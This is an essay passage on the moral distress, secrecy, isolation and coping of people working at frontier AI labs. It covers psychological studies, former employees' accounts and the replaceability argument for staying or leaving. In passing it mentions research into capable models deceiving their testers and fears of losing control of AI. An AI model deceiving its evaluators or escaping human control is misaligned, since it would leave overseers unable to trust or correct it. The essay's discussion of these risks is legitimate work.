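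Still, her certainty is easier to shake than the nurses'. A doctor who doubted the nurses could check by spending an afternoon with Mr Jones, but nobody can check a figure of one in a million. Her managers may have thought about the risk as carefully as she has and decided that the model's benefits outweigh it. If their arguments leave her unsure, she still has moral distress in Morley's sense but no longer in Jameton's.

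Sceptics can fairly object that nothing constrains her if the act she thinks right is to have no part in the run. She took the job knowing what the lab builds, earns far more than a nurse, and could probably find other work. She can ask for a different task or resign, and although fear of losing a job counts as an internal constraint, it is a weaker excuse for someone with large savings. The objection largely fails if she thinks the right act is to delay the run, since it may start on Monday whether she resigns or not. Jameton's second definition, published some 30 years after his first, suits this situation better. It describes people who have clear moral judgements about a society's practices but have difficulty finding anywhere to express them.

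At Thursday's planning meeting she says the run should wait. Her manager thanks her and says the company's leaders have accepted the risk. On Sunday night she repairs a fault that would have delayed the start, because that is her job and everyone is waiting. She was angry on Thursday, but by Monday she is mostly ashamed that she didn't take her concern to the head of safety when she could have.

The engineer's contribution is tiny, but so is almost everyone's, and the possible harm is enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If her one night of repair work increased the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of that amount, her share is eight expected deaths, though both guesses could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Few people feel such numbers in proportion, and an engineer watching a progress bar doesn't see the harm as a nurse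 does when a patient she knows has a bruise.

The model comes out some months later, and people find it useful. The nursing account fits this situation least well. The nurses saw Mr Jones and his carers come to harm, which confirmed their judgement, but the engineer sees nothing go wrong and may decide that she worried too much. The good outcome is very weak evidence that she did, because a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster almost always turns out well, however reckless it was. If she sees this, she will go into the next launch remembering that nobody listened, and may say less. The crescendo effect should therefore appear mainly in engineers whose fears survive a series of harmless launches. The others may relax, and some may be right to do so.

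### What software engineers report

The closest evidence comes from studies of software engineers, most of whom worry about harms much smaller than human extinction. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people in 2022 about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

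One interviewee's story follows the nursing sequence closely. A client wanted software that rounded down property locations, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The engineer had lost belongings in a flood and thought this was serious. He suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit. He described anxiety and depression afterwards, and said he tried not to get too involved in later jobs so that it would be "easier to cut and run". He left several jobs over ethical concerns, and was once so distraught at what an employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work.

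Companies took some concerns more seriously. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not help rush out an update that might endanger patients. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Even the engineer in the insurance story got a response when he reported an error in software for simulating construction cranes. The company investigated eagerly because there had been several serious crane accidents.

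Whether raising a concern succeeded depended partly on how much of the business it called into question. Companies generally want their cranes to be safe. But an interviewee who worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself saw no point in speaking up, because he would in effect have been asking the founders to close the company. An engineer at a frontier lab who wants two more weeks of testing is in a similar position to the hospital engineer. One who thinks nobody should build such models yet is in the position of the man at the payday lender, and would probably feel much more powerless, even at the same lab with the same manager.

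Widder and colleagues sought out people who had concerns, so their study can't show how common such experiences are. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time. Most were contractors or wrote software for other businesses, and several said money worries or a work visa limited what they could risk. A well-paid researcher at a frontier lab may have less to fear.

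Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed a broader group of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior.

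Some of the 74% are probably torn between conscience and career, and Miklian and Hoelscher suggest job pressure, a sense of duty and the belief that someone else would do the work as possible reasons. But more than half of the developers at social media and advertising firms said that they would build such a feature "without significant objection". People who see little wrong with a task are not being kept from doing what they think is right. The question was also hypothetical, the sample was not random, and people may act differently from how they said they would when a manager is waiting for an answer.

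Two other studies point to the employer as the obstacle. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software workers in various countries and found that they often lacked the support they needed to deal with ethical problems. Women, disabled people and people from racial minorities reported ethical concerns more often, but also felt more able to do something about them. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine AI practitioners about bias in AI systems. They described having to justify fairness in workplaces that ran on deadlines and budgets, and said that good intentions weakened over time. Nine interviews can't establish a pattern, but this weakening is roughly what one would expect if repeated compromise made people numb.

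People who feel powerless may also be partly mistaken. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers. They had some authority to step in for ethical reasons, but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were already making. The engineer who repaired the fault on Sunday night might not have thought of the repair as a decision.

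## Isolation, and how people keep fear out of the working day

The engineer who repaired the fault on Sunday night may be unable to tell her husband why she is upset. If colleagues have found that an unreleased model can do something alarming, the result is probably confidential. She can say that she is afraid of AI, as many people in the industry do publicly. But she can't tell him what she saw that week that made the fear worse, so he may think it is the same vague worry she had last month.

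About a third of the people in Greenberg's survey reported loneliness or isolation. Secrecy is one possible cause. Another is holding a belief that family and friends find strange, which can isolate even someone who has no secrets.

### Secrets from work

*The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) tested whether secrets are tiring because people have to hide them, using ten studies that covered more than 13,000 secrets. It counted people as having a secret from the moment they intended to withhold something, even if nobody ever asked about it. Participants' minds wandered to their secrets far more often than they had to hide them in conversation. Those whose minds wandered to a secret more often had lower well-being, however often they had to hide it. Frequent hiding did not predict lower well-being in the same way.

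If this applies to the engineer, thinking about the test result while washing up spoils her evening, even if her husband asks no questions.

Unhappy people tend to brood, so low well-being might cause their minds to wander to secrets. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* reports a two-week diary study of 240 people and a study that sampled the experiences of another 207 over a week. People felt worse when a secret came to mind uninvited, but not when they chose to think about it. Those in the second study still felt worse about two hours after such an uninvited thought. This makes it less likely that bad moods explain the whole link, although a bad day could still cause both the thoughts and the mood.

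Columbia Magazine quotes Slepian as saying that people who hold back something important build "a wall" between themselves and others. Someone hiding an affair chose to hide it and can take down that wall by confessing, but an engineer who reveals a work secret without her employer's permission may lose her job or face prosecution.

Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, studied employers' secrets directly. In their first study, 592 full-time employees in the US and Britain rated 3,046 work secrets, some current and some they no longer had to keep. Current secrets made people feel more isolated than former ones did, but also higher in status. Both differences were small. They were less than a fifth of a point, while ratings typically varied by more than a point. A week later, 496 of the employees rated how stressful each secret was. Current secrets were not clearly more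 stressful than former ones, but the more isolating a secret felt, the more stressful it was. In a later study of US federal employees, those whose jobs required secrecy reported both more stress and more meaning.

Only 3% of the first study's participants worked in technology, and their secrets included clients' names, finances and upcoming layoffs. Nobody seems to have repeated the research with people whose secrets concern a possible catastrophe. Such secrets might be harder to stop thinking about and might confer more status.

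*Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, a memoir by Vendrov (2026), gives some idea of secrecy inside a frontier lab. Vendrov held a junior job at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, and the company had about forty employees when he started. An FBI agent told the staff that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. At two o'clock one morning, unable to sleep, Vendrov messaged a stranger on Twitter who wrote about language models. The stranger phoned him and then put him in touch with a friend, with whom he had a long and unsettling conversation. Afterwards he thought about reporting it to Anthropic's security team, although he couldn't remember sharing anything confidential.

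Vendrov lay awake worrying about AI assistants, not extinction. He feared that AI companies were filling the world with assistants that behaved like traumatised bureaucrats, because powerful customers wanted them that way. He wrote his account from memory more than three years later, and warns that he favoured emotionally intense moments, partly because he could describe them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Such an account would leave out quiet weeks when secrecy bothered nobody.

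### A fear that few people at home share

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez said that many friends and relatives of people in her field either don't understand why they consider AI such a serious problem or don't care enough to change what they do. Therapists may not help either. Ivanov's Bella had one who treated her fear as irrational. Greenberg explained how a standard method in cognitive behavioural therapy can fail. Someone who worries that an unanswered text means a friend dislikes them may list the evidence for and against, and the worry often shrinks. But a person who has spent years reading about AI risk has already weighed the evidence and concluded that the danger is real, so being told to consider it sounds like a suggestion that they haven't.

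The therapist could still be right about the danger. Years of reading can make a client an expert, but can also leave them knowing mainly one side's arguments. The two are unlikely to settle a question that divides the field, and it is hard for the client to feel understood while they try.

Many people who work in AI don't share the fear either. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly dismissed Coxon's warnings outright.

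Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on San Francisco's AI subcultures, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 podcast interview that "doomer" had become a slur there. It suggests a pessimist with no initiative, who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. People gain status by building something disruptive and boasting about it. Technical safety research has met less of this contempt, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have warned of the danger. But a young engineer could still find her fear as hard to mention at some parties as at a family dinner.

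People who fear a catastrophe naturally seek out others who won't laugh at them. But a researcher whose colleagues, housemates and friends all expect a catastrophe rarely hears a good argument against it, and might lose much of her social life if she changed her mind. Circles of people who think the danger is nonsense have the same problem. Sun described AI communities in general as so insular that their members don't notice how little their hopes appeal to other people. For example, many look forward to endless leisure, while most Americans want to work.

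People outside work sometimes notice unhappiness that colleagues miss. A friend who went to the opera with Vendrov told him he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. Vendrov knew it was true, but he couldn't win the arguments at work, so he decided he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. He became very ill over Christmas.

### Psychic numbing and doubling

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton developed an explanation of how people who lie awake afraid might still manage to work the next morning. In 1962 he began with people in far worse circumstances, interviewing about 75 survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him they had seen the dead and dying around them clearly but had soon stopped feeling anything. Lifton called this reduced capacity to feel psychic numbing.

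Lifton later argued that people who design nuclear weapons or plan their use also numb themselves, though they may never have seen a victim. He inferred the designers' numbness, whereas the survivors had described their own loss of feeling. The inference is hard to test, because a calm designer may be numb or may just think that nuclear war is unlikely.

In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), Lifton proposed another mechanism, which he called doubling. A person forms a second self that lives by the rules of a terrible place, while the original self goes on much as before. Doctors at Auschwitz selected prisoners for the gas chambers and went home on leave to their wives and children. Lifton interviewed former prisoners and 28 doctors involved in Nazi medicine, only a few of whom had worked in camps. He and the sociologist Eric Markusen applied the idea to nuclear weapons professionals in *The Genocidal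 Mentality* (1990), but insisted that these people were not Nazis.

The evidence shows that some of the doctors behaved very differently in two places, but a second self can't be observed. They also spoke decades later, when they had every reason to believe that some decent part of them had survived. A milder explanation may be enough for ordinary technical work, since people can put a thought aside without having two selves, as a surgeon does when she stops thinking about her patient's children during an operation.

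The two ideas at least predict different things. Numbing should dull an engineer's fear at home as well as at work, while doubling, or the surgeon's kind of concentration, would let her be calm at work and still frightened at night.

### How nuclear strategists talked

Carol Cohn's "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987) describes American nuclear strategists and the words they used at work. In 1984 she attended a summer workshop they ran for college teachers, and she then spent a year among strategists at a university centre. She was surprised to like many of them. They called dead civilians "collateral damage" and attacks on cities "countervalue" attacks, and they pronounced SLCMs (submarine-launched cruise missiles) "slick'ems".

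When Cohn asked questions in ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. They began to listen once she learned their vocabulary, but she could no longer say what she had come to say. The nearest term to "peace", for instance, was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance between weapons. She also enjoyed talking this way, and the more she did it, the less nuclear war frightened her. She explained that people using this vocabulary always speak as users of the weapons, never as victims.

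Cohn opposed the strategists' way of thinking, so her report that her fear faded is valuable evidence. But it is one person's report, and the vocabulary may not have been the cause. A year among calm, friendly experts might have reassured her even if they had spoken plainly. Her essay also can't show that different words would have led to different weapons or plans.

In a 1993 essay, "Wars, Wimps, and Women", Cohn retold a physicist's story about what could happen to someone who broke the habit of keeping feelings out of work. He and his colleagues were modelling a nuclear attack, and when they changed some assumptions, the estimate of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. People around the table remarked how good it was that the number was only 30 million. He suddenly heard what they were saying and blurted out his reaction. Nobody answered or even looked at him. He told Cohn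 that he had "felt like a woman", and he took care never to do it again.

### Weapons scientists at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, began fieldwork in the late 1980s among weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. He reported in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that the scientists varied widely in their politics and included liberals and regular churchgoers. Many had thought about the ethics of their work. Most believed that nuclear weapons deterred war, and that designing them well helped ensure nobody ever used them.

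Secrecy kept nuclear weapons designers from discussing much of their work with their families, and it also drew them closer to one another. Tests mattered most to their careers. Designers sometimes spent years preparing a single underground explosion in Nevada, then waited anxiously to see whether the device would behave as calculated. Success brought relief, confidence and the respect of colleagues.

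Gusterson had no security clearance, so he relied on what scientists told him about the tests. They described their own anxiety and relief, and he interpreted the tests as working like rituals, which give people a feeling of mastery over something dangerous and uncertain. Each success proved to the scientists that they could control a nuclear explosion, and he thought this made it easier to believe that people could control nuclear weapons in general. The broader belief doesn't follow, because a successful test shows that the designer understands the bomb but is no evidence about whether a president will launch one.

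Gusterson thought these scientists had learned to feel safe through their training, their tests and one another's company. He also studied anti-nuclear activists, and he saw that they had learned their fear, partly from films and talks that encouraged them to picture a bomb falling on their own town. On this view, neither group's feelings were more natural than the other's. Gusterson rejected the idea that the scientists were simply in denial, because it assumes that terror is the natural response to nuclear weapons and that anyone who is calm must be suppressing it.

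This is a good reply to anyone who treats calm as a symptom. It leaves open whether the calm was justified, which depends on whether deterrence works and for how long. It also applies less well to an engineer who says her work has a 10% chance of killing everyone and is calm anyway. Most of the Livermore scientists thought their work made the world safer, so their calm did not obviously conflict with their beliefs.

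### What former lab employees describe

Cohn's strategists avoided mentioning victims, but people at some AI labs mention them over lunch. Vendrov recalls a lunch at Anthropic where someone said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them were there because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. The reply led to an awkward pause, and then the conversation moved on.

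In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site, recounts the interviews at length. They had left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, and others objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led an economic research team at OpenAI, worried most that changes to people's jobs would be painful.

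Coxon was one of the eight. He said the job had at first felt much like other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but it seemed he could leave the philosophical questions and strategy to others. By the time he resigned, he had seen what his colleagues expected of the next models and realised he might be truly afraid of what they were about to train. A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year convinced him to resign. He had assumed society would be taking AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close, but the plans he heard didn't rely on that.

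Lifton might say that the mathematics had numbed Coxon and the numbness wore off. A simpler explanation is that the models of 2023 were much weaker, so Coxon could reasonably have been calm about them and then become frightened as models improved.

He also said that, if both sides were polite enough, one could tell people they were about to destroy the world, discuss it gently and then end the Zoom call. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI until 2024, said its leaders were good at listening to everyone's concerns and agreeing, but then did nothing. In both accounts, people discuss the danger openly and then go back to work. Frequent talk may even make the danger easier to live with, as words such as "extinction" become routine.

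Being busy may have a similar effect, because people who are rushed probably have little time to be afraid. In a resignation essay in The Atlantic that Huxiu also summarises, David Robinson, who was responsible for the safety reports on twelve of OpenAI's model releases, wrote that he and his colleagues rushed from one release to the next with little time to consider fundamental change.

Some fear still gets through. According to The News International, Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making back-up plans and that some were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable. This looks more like doubling than numbing, since they prepare for the disaster in their own time and build the technology at work. They could also simply be taking precautions against something they think unlikely, as people do when they buy flood insurance.

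Sun's interviews also suggest that researchers at frontier labs still have feelings about what they are building. She spoke with them for about an hour each, off the record, and asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. She told Qureshi that almost all of them said they had no idea, that it was a scary time and that few jobs would be left. Some of them were her friends, however, and they were talking about work rather than death.

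In resignation posts quoted by Fortune, Coxon urged lab researchers to "consider what the next few years will actually feel like". He apparently thought his colleagues knew the odds but hadn't pictured the result. He may be right about many of them, but he and the other seven are poor guides to people who stayed, because whatever had kept their own worries manageable had probably stopped working by the time they left.

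### Bandura's eight ways of avoiding self-blame

The psychologist Albert Bandura focused more on reasoning than on numbness. He thought that most people refrain from harmful acts because they would condemn themselves afterwards, and that certain habits of thought switch this self-condemnation off. He called these habits moral disengagement and listed eight. The examples below are from technical work, and some are invented.

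| Mechanism | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a good purpose | A lab gathers money and power now so that it can use them to make AI safe later |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a mild name | A strategist calls dead civilians "collateral damage" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | A researcher points out that a rival lab is more reckless |
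| Displacement of responsibility | Treats a superior as the one responsible | An engineer starts a training run because the company's leaders have accepted the risk |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Treats the blame as spread too thinly to matter | One of 300 people who trained a model feels that nobody in particular did it |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the harm | A weapons designer thinks about a bomb's yield and never about burns |
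| Dehumanisation | Thinks of the victims as less than human | An AI enthusiast calls people "monkeys" |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | A developer says that users who came to harm should have known not to trust a chatbot |

Kokotajlo described the first kind of reasoning to New York Magazine. He had repeatedly heard that a lab should accumulate power and credibility and then use them for good, and he called the result a moral debt because the harm comes before the good. Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described the third kind. He said Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil, while OpenAI talked more about the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks. At a conference workshop, Sun met a man who worried that the "monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after machines became more intelligent. She didn't think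 such views were common inside the labs.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues had students punish other people's mistakes with what the students believed were electric shocks. The students gave stronger shocks if they had overheard someone describe the victims as animalistic, or if they thought they shared responsibility for the shock with others. In 2005, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 246 staff at three American prisons that carry out executions. Members of the execution teams showed the most moral disengagement, while staff who comforted the families showed the least. The job may have led the execution teams to think this way, or people who already thought this way may have been more willing to do it.

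Applying the list to AI labs could be unfair. The name "moral disengagement" implies that the reasoning is an excuse, but several entries in the table could be sound. For example, a rival lab may really be more reckless, and military planners need some term for civilian deaths. Bandura's theory can describe how a person avoids self-blame, but it offers no way to judge whether the person deserves any.

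One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to see what happens when the facts change. Suppose a researcher justifies rushing by pointing to a careless competitor. If the competitor becomes careful, she should want to slow down. If she quickly finds a new justification instead, the first one was probably not her real reason.

### The attraction of being an insider

Work that frightens people can also thrill them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg said that it is incredibly attractive to believe one has special knowledge on which the fate of the world depends, and that this happens in many fields. The belief gives people something important to do and a group to do it with. Conspiracy theorists and people who discover real dangers can both feel this attraction, so it does not show whether the belief is true.

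Slepian and colleagues found a milder version of this in ordinary workplaces. Secrets that made employees feel higher in status also made their work feel more meaningful, perhaps because an employer who shares a secret is showing trust. Job satisfaction tended to be lower when employees felt more stress and higher when they found more meaning in their work. Slepian told Columbia Business School that, of these two effects, "neither outweighs the other". An engineer could therefore find keeping secrets lonely and stressful but still be about as satisfied with her job as anyone else.

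Vendrov felt the pull in a conversation with one of Anthropic's co-founders before he joined the company. Vendrov said that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder leaned forward and told him that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly and that they trusted him. Looking back, Vendrov thinks he decided to take the job at that moment.

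The company's sense of mission also affected how employees behaved. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had done, and he agreed. After a sushi chef served the staff one evening, a co-founder wrote that the meal had made him uncomfortable and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Coxon described a similar spirit in 2026, when Anthropic was far larger. Employees argued at length in writing but switched quickly to duller, lower-status work if the company needed it, and they called themselves "ants".

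Such a group can make a frightening job bearable, and even enjoyable, but it also makes leaving feel dangerous. Coxon told New York Magazine that staying at a lab is one way to cope with powerlessness, because people inside can at least watch the next model being developed and feel they have some part in it. Kokotajlo recalled that a researcher told him he was nothing now and asked who would protect him.

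## Why worried people stay

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes safety researchers at AI companies who want to do what is right but feel trapped, because carrying on may mean taking part in enormous harm, and they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. Coxon told Time magazine that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

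### The case for working inside

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. In the essay announcing his move, he gave a double-digit probability that this kind of technology destroys humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing this, that no company had an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would not let any of them build superintelligence yet.

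Carlsmith joined Anthropic because the industry seemed worse to him without it. He thought the only good reason for a company to attempt superintelligence was that someone else would otherwise build it. A leading company can show its rivals how to test for danger, publish credible evidence of danger from its own systems, and support regulation. Carlsmith was not certain that Anthropic did more good than harm, but he thought a safety researcher could do good even at a company that made the world more dangerous.

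Safety research may also need resources that only the labs have. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. A researcher studying how a very capable model might deceive its testers can learn only a limited amount from a weaker one. 80,000 Hours also thought that good practices could spread from one lab to others. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, which seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies.

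Such gains can be temporary. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. An employee who had stayed because of that pledge would no longer have had that reason to stay.

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at frontier labs are among the best for reducing the danger, but it advises against taking one mainly to influence the company's decisions. It also thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs there probably speed up the development of dangerous systems. The case for staying is therefore much stronger for someone who studies deception in models than for an engineer who keeps the chips running. The engineer has to rely mostly on the claim that someone else would do the job if she left.

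### The replaceability argument

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) that the difference a worker makes depends on what would happen if someone else took the job. He imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turned the job down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and save nine, so by taking it she saves only one more life a week. The same reasoning applies to harmful work. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes climate change worse only if the company emits more with her than it would with her replacement. If she also gives much of her salary to good charities, which her replacement probably wouldn't do, her taking the job may leave the world better off.

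For someone at an AI lab, let c be the risk of catastrophe that her work adds, r the share of that risk that a replacement would have added anyway, and s the risk that her presence removes. If she stays, the risk changes by c − s. If she leaves, it rises by rc. Staying therefore reduces risk, compared with leaving, only if

s > (1 − r)c

The right-hand side is the part of the harm that happens only because she, rather than someone else, does the job.

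Suppose that a year of her work adds 100 in a billion to the chance that everyone dies, and that she removes 20 in a billion by pressing for more careful testing. If a replacement would have added 90% as much risk, her work adds only 10 in a billion more than the replacement's would. She removes more than that, so she should stay, which lowers the risk by 10 in a billion, or 80 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. But if a replacement would have added only 60% as much, her work adds 40 in a billion more, and staying adds 160 expected deaths. She should stay only if the percentage is above 80%, and she has no way of knowing whether it is 75% or 85%.

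She can't measure r because she will never see what her replacement would have done. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* points out that a lab usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably get less done. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talented people, in which case some of her work might not get done at all. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference* (2012) that a replacement also leaves a job that somebody else must fill, that person leaves another, and so on. Hiring her replacement from a rival lab may slow the rival down a little, but hiring from a charity that tests models for danger would leave the charity with one fewer tester.

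It is hard even to know whether c is positive. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Slowing down could also be harmful if computing power keeps accumulating in the meantime and makes progress more sudden when it resumes.

A disaster that a worried technologist prevents by staying leaves no trace. If she persuades her manager to test a model for two more weeks and nothing goes wrong, she can't tell whether the testing mattered, whereas Sophie in MacAskill's example could at least add up her donations.

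80,000 Hours once promoted this kind of reasoning but later grew cautious about it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that anyone who uses replaceability to argue that their job has little impact needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors. By 2024 it thought the effect was usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

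The inequality also leaves out what she would do instead. If she could reduce the risk by e by working elsewhere, staying is better only if s − (1 − r)c is greater than e. Many people think some acts are wrong even if someone else would do them anyway. MacAskill did not defend taking "reprehensible" jobs, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, to earn money for charity. He put jobs at petrochemical and arms companies in a milder class, which he called morally controversial. An engineer who thinks her work has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone has to decide which class her job belongs to.

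### Why the reasoning is tempting

People are more willing to do something they think is wrong when others might do it anyway. For *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech had some participants decide alone whether to accept money in return for the death of a mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. A significantly larger share chose the money in the groups.

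Their reasoning may have been sound. One person's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse, and if each has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of that is 1 in 128. Falk and Szech (2016) call this reasoning "replacement logic" and suggest that people may deliberately seek out settings where it applies. The case for refusing is stronger in a lab in one respect, because one replacement engineer can't do the work of everyone who leaves, whereas a single participant in the experiment could kill all eight mice.

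Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks he once deceived himself about his own work. In an open letter to researchers at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), he wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He could no longer believe this once ChatGPT was released in 2022, and he began working to reduce the risks.

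Someone who wants to stay can bias the inequality by adjusting her estimates, with each change well within the range of reasonable disagreement. Suppose her honest guesses are c = 100, r = 0.7 and s = 20. The harm that depends on her is c(1 − r) = 30, which is more than s, so she should leave. If she lowers c to 80 and raises r to 0.8, that harm falls to 16, which is less than s, so she should stay.

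People who urge others to leave can be biased too. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join such efforts. Anyone who has given up a well-paid job also has a motive to believe that leaving was right. Carlsmith took precautions against his bias. He had published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company's staff. He also meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares lose value. These steps can't remove the bias, but they make it easier for him to change his mind.

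### Bengio's appeal and the replies to it

Bengio accepted that there are real reasons to stay, especially insiders' access to information and resources. But he objected that the labs' safety work does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the two usual justifications for racing: that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and that a particular company must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely.

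If he is right, everyone would be safer if the race stopped, but one resignation might not slow it. Bengio's better argument is that people who leave have somewhere useful to go. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. In the inequality, this raises e, the risk that someone could remove by working elsewhere. How much e rises depends on whether a researcher can do equally good safety work without a lab's newest models.

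A second objection is that people at every lab can reason the same way. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* describes xAI as created to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, proposes that worried staff leave to found a safer lab, with a nonprofit board that can fire the chief executive. The joke is that OpenAI began with much the same plan, and Anthropic's founders then left it over safety concerns.

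Some of these people may be more careful than their rivals, but they can't all be. Their reasoning is also partly self-fulfilling, because an engineer is easier to replace when many other qualified people have decided that refusing is pointless. If several hundred left together, the labs would have more trouble replacing them, and r would fall for each one. Leaving as part of a group might therefore be right even for an engineer who would be right to stay when deciding alone.

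Critics also argue that worried employees make a company look more responsible than it is. Carlsmith shared this concern and listed his disagreements with Anthropic partly to show how limited his endorsement was. He was also uneasy that Anthropic had hired so much of the AI safety community, which could encourage groupthink and make outsiders reluctant to criticise the company. A famous safety researcher probably has more influence inside a lab than an unknown one, but also lends it more credibility.

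Employees who stay can still speak out, as Hubinger and Marks did after Coxon resigned. Such frankness can alarm the public, but it can also reassure people, who may think that a company with such honest employees must be run responsibly.

*Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post written after Hinton left Google, urges employees to quit at once and supplies a short resignation letter for them to copy. One reader thought AI had a more than 50% chance of killing everyone but still advised staying. The reader argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making models more capable and would care far less about the danger. The reader also thought it would be better to have worried people in the labs when many workers try together to persuade their bosses to pause.

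The poster suggested a strike or a union instead, expecting that a lab wouldn't dare fire expensive researchers in front of the press. The reader thought a strike now would just get people fired, but one in a year or two might achieve something. The poster replied that this might be too late.

The reader's advice makes sense only if the day comes and people recognise it. Danger may increase a little with each model, so there would always be a case for waiting for a clearer sign. Someone who stays for this reason could write down in advance what would count as the day and show it to a friend outside the company who will remember it.

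Another reader objected to the tone of the post, which told employees that they were smart enough to see through their own self-deception. The reader compared this to a preacher telling atheists that they already know God exists. An employee who sincerely thinks that staying reduces the danger will learn nothing from the accusation and may stop listening.

### Shares, vesting dates and visas

Frontier labs pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees usually earn these gradually, which is called vesting. At American start-ups, vesting commonly takes four years, and the employee gets nothing until the end of the first. An engineer with a $2 million grant on these terms gets none of it if she resigns after eleven months. If she resigns after two years, she keeps half and gives up the other $1 million. Coxon left two months before his first vesting date.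 Employees who stay may always have another date worth waiting for, because companies often award new grants before the old ones finish vesting.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company* warns that some people stay longer than they think they should because of such "golden handcuffs". Wanting to do good with the money can make it harder to leave. An engineer who has pledged most of her shares to charity, as Vendrov did, may feel that resigning before the shares vest would take money from people who need it.

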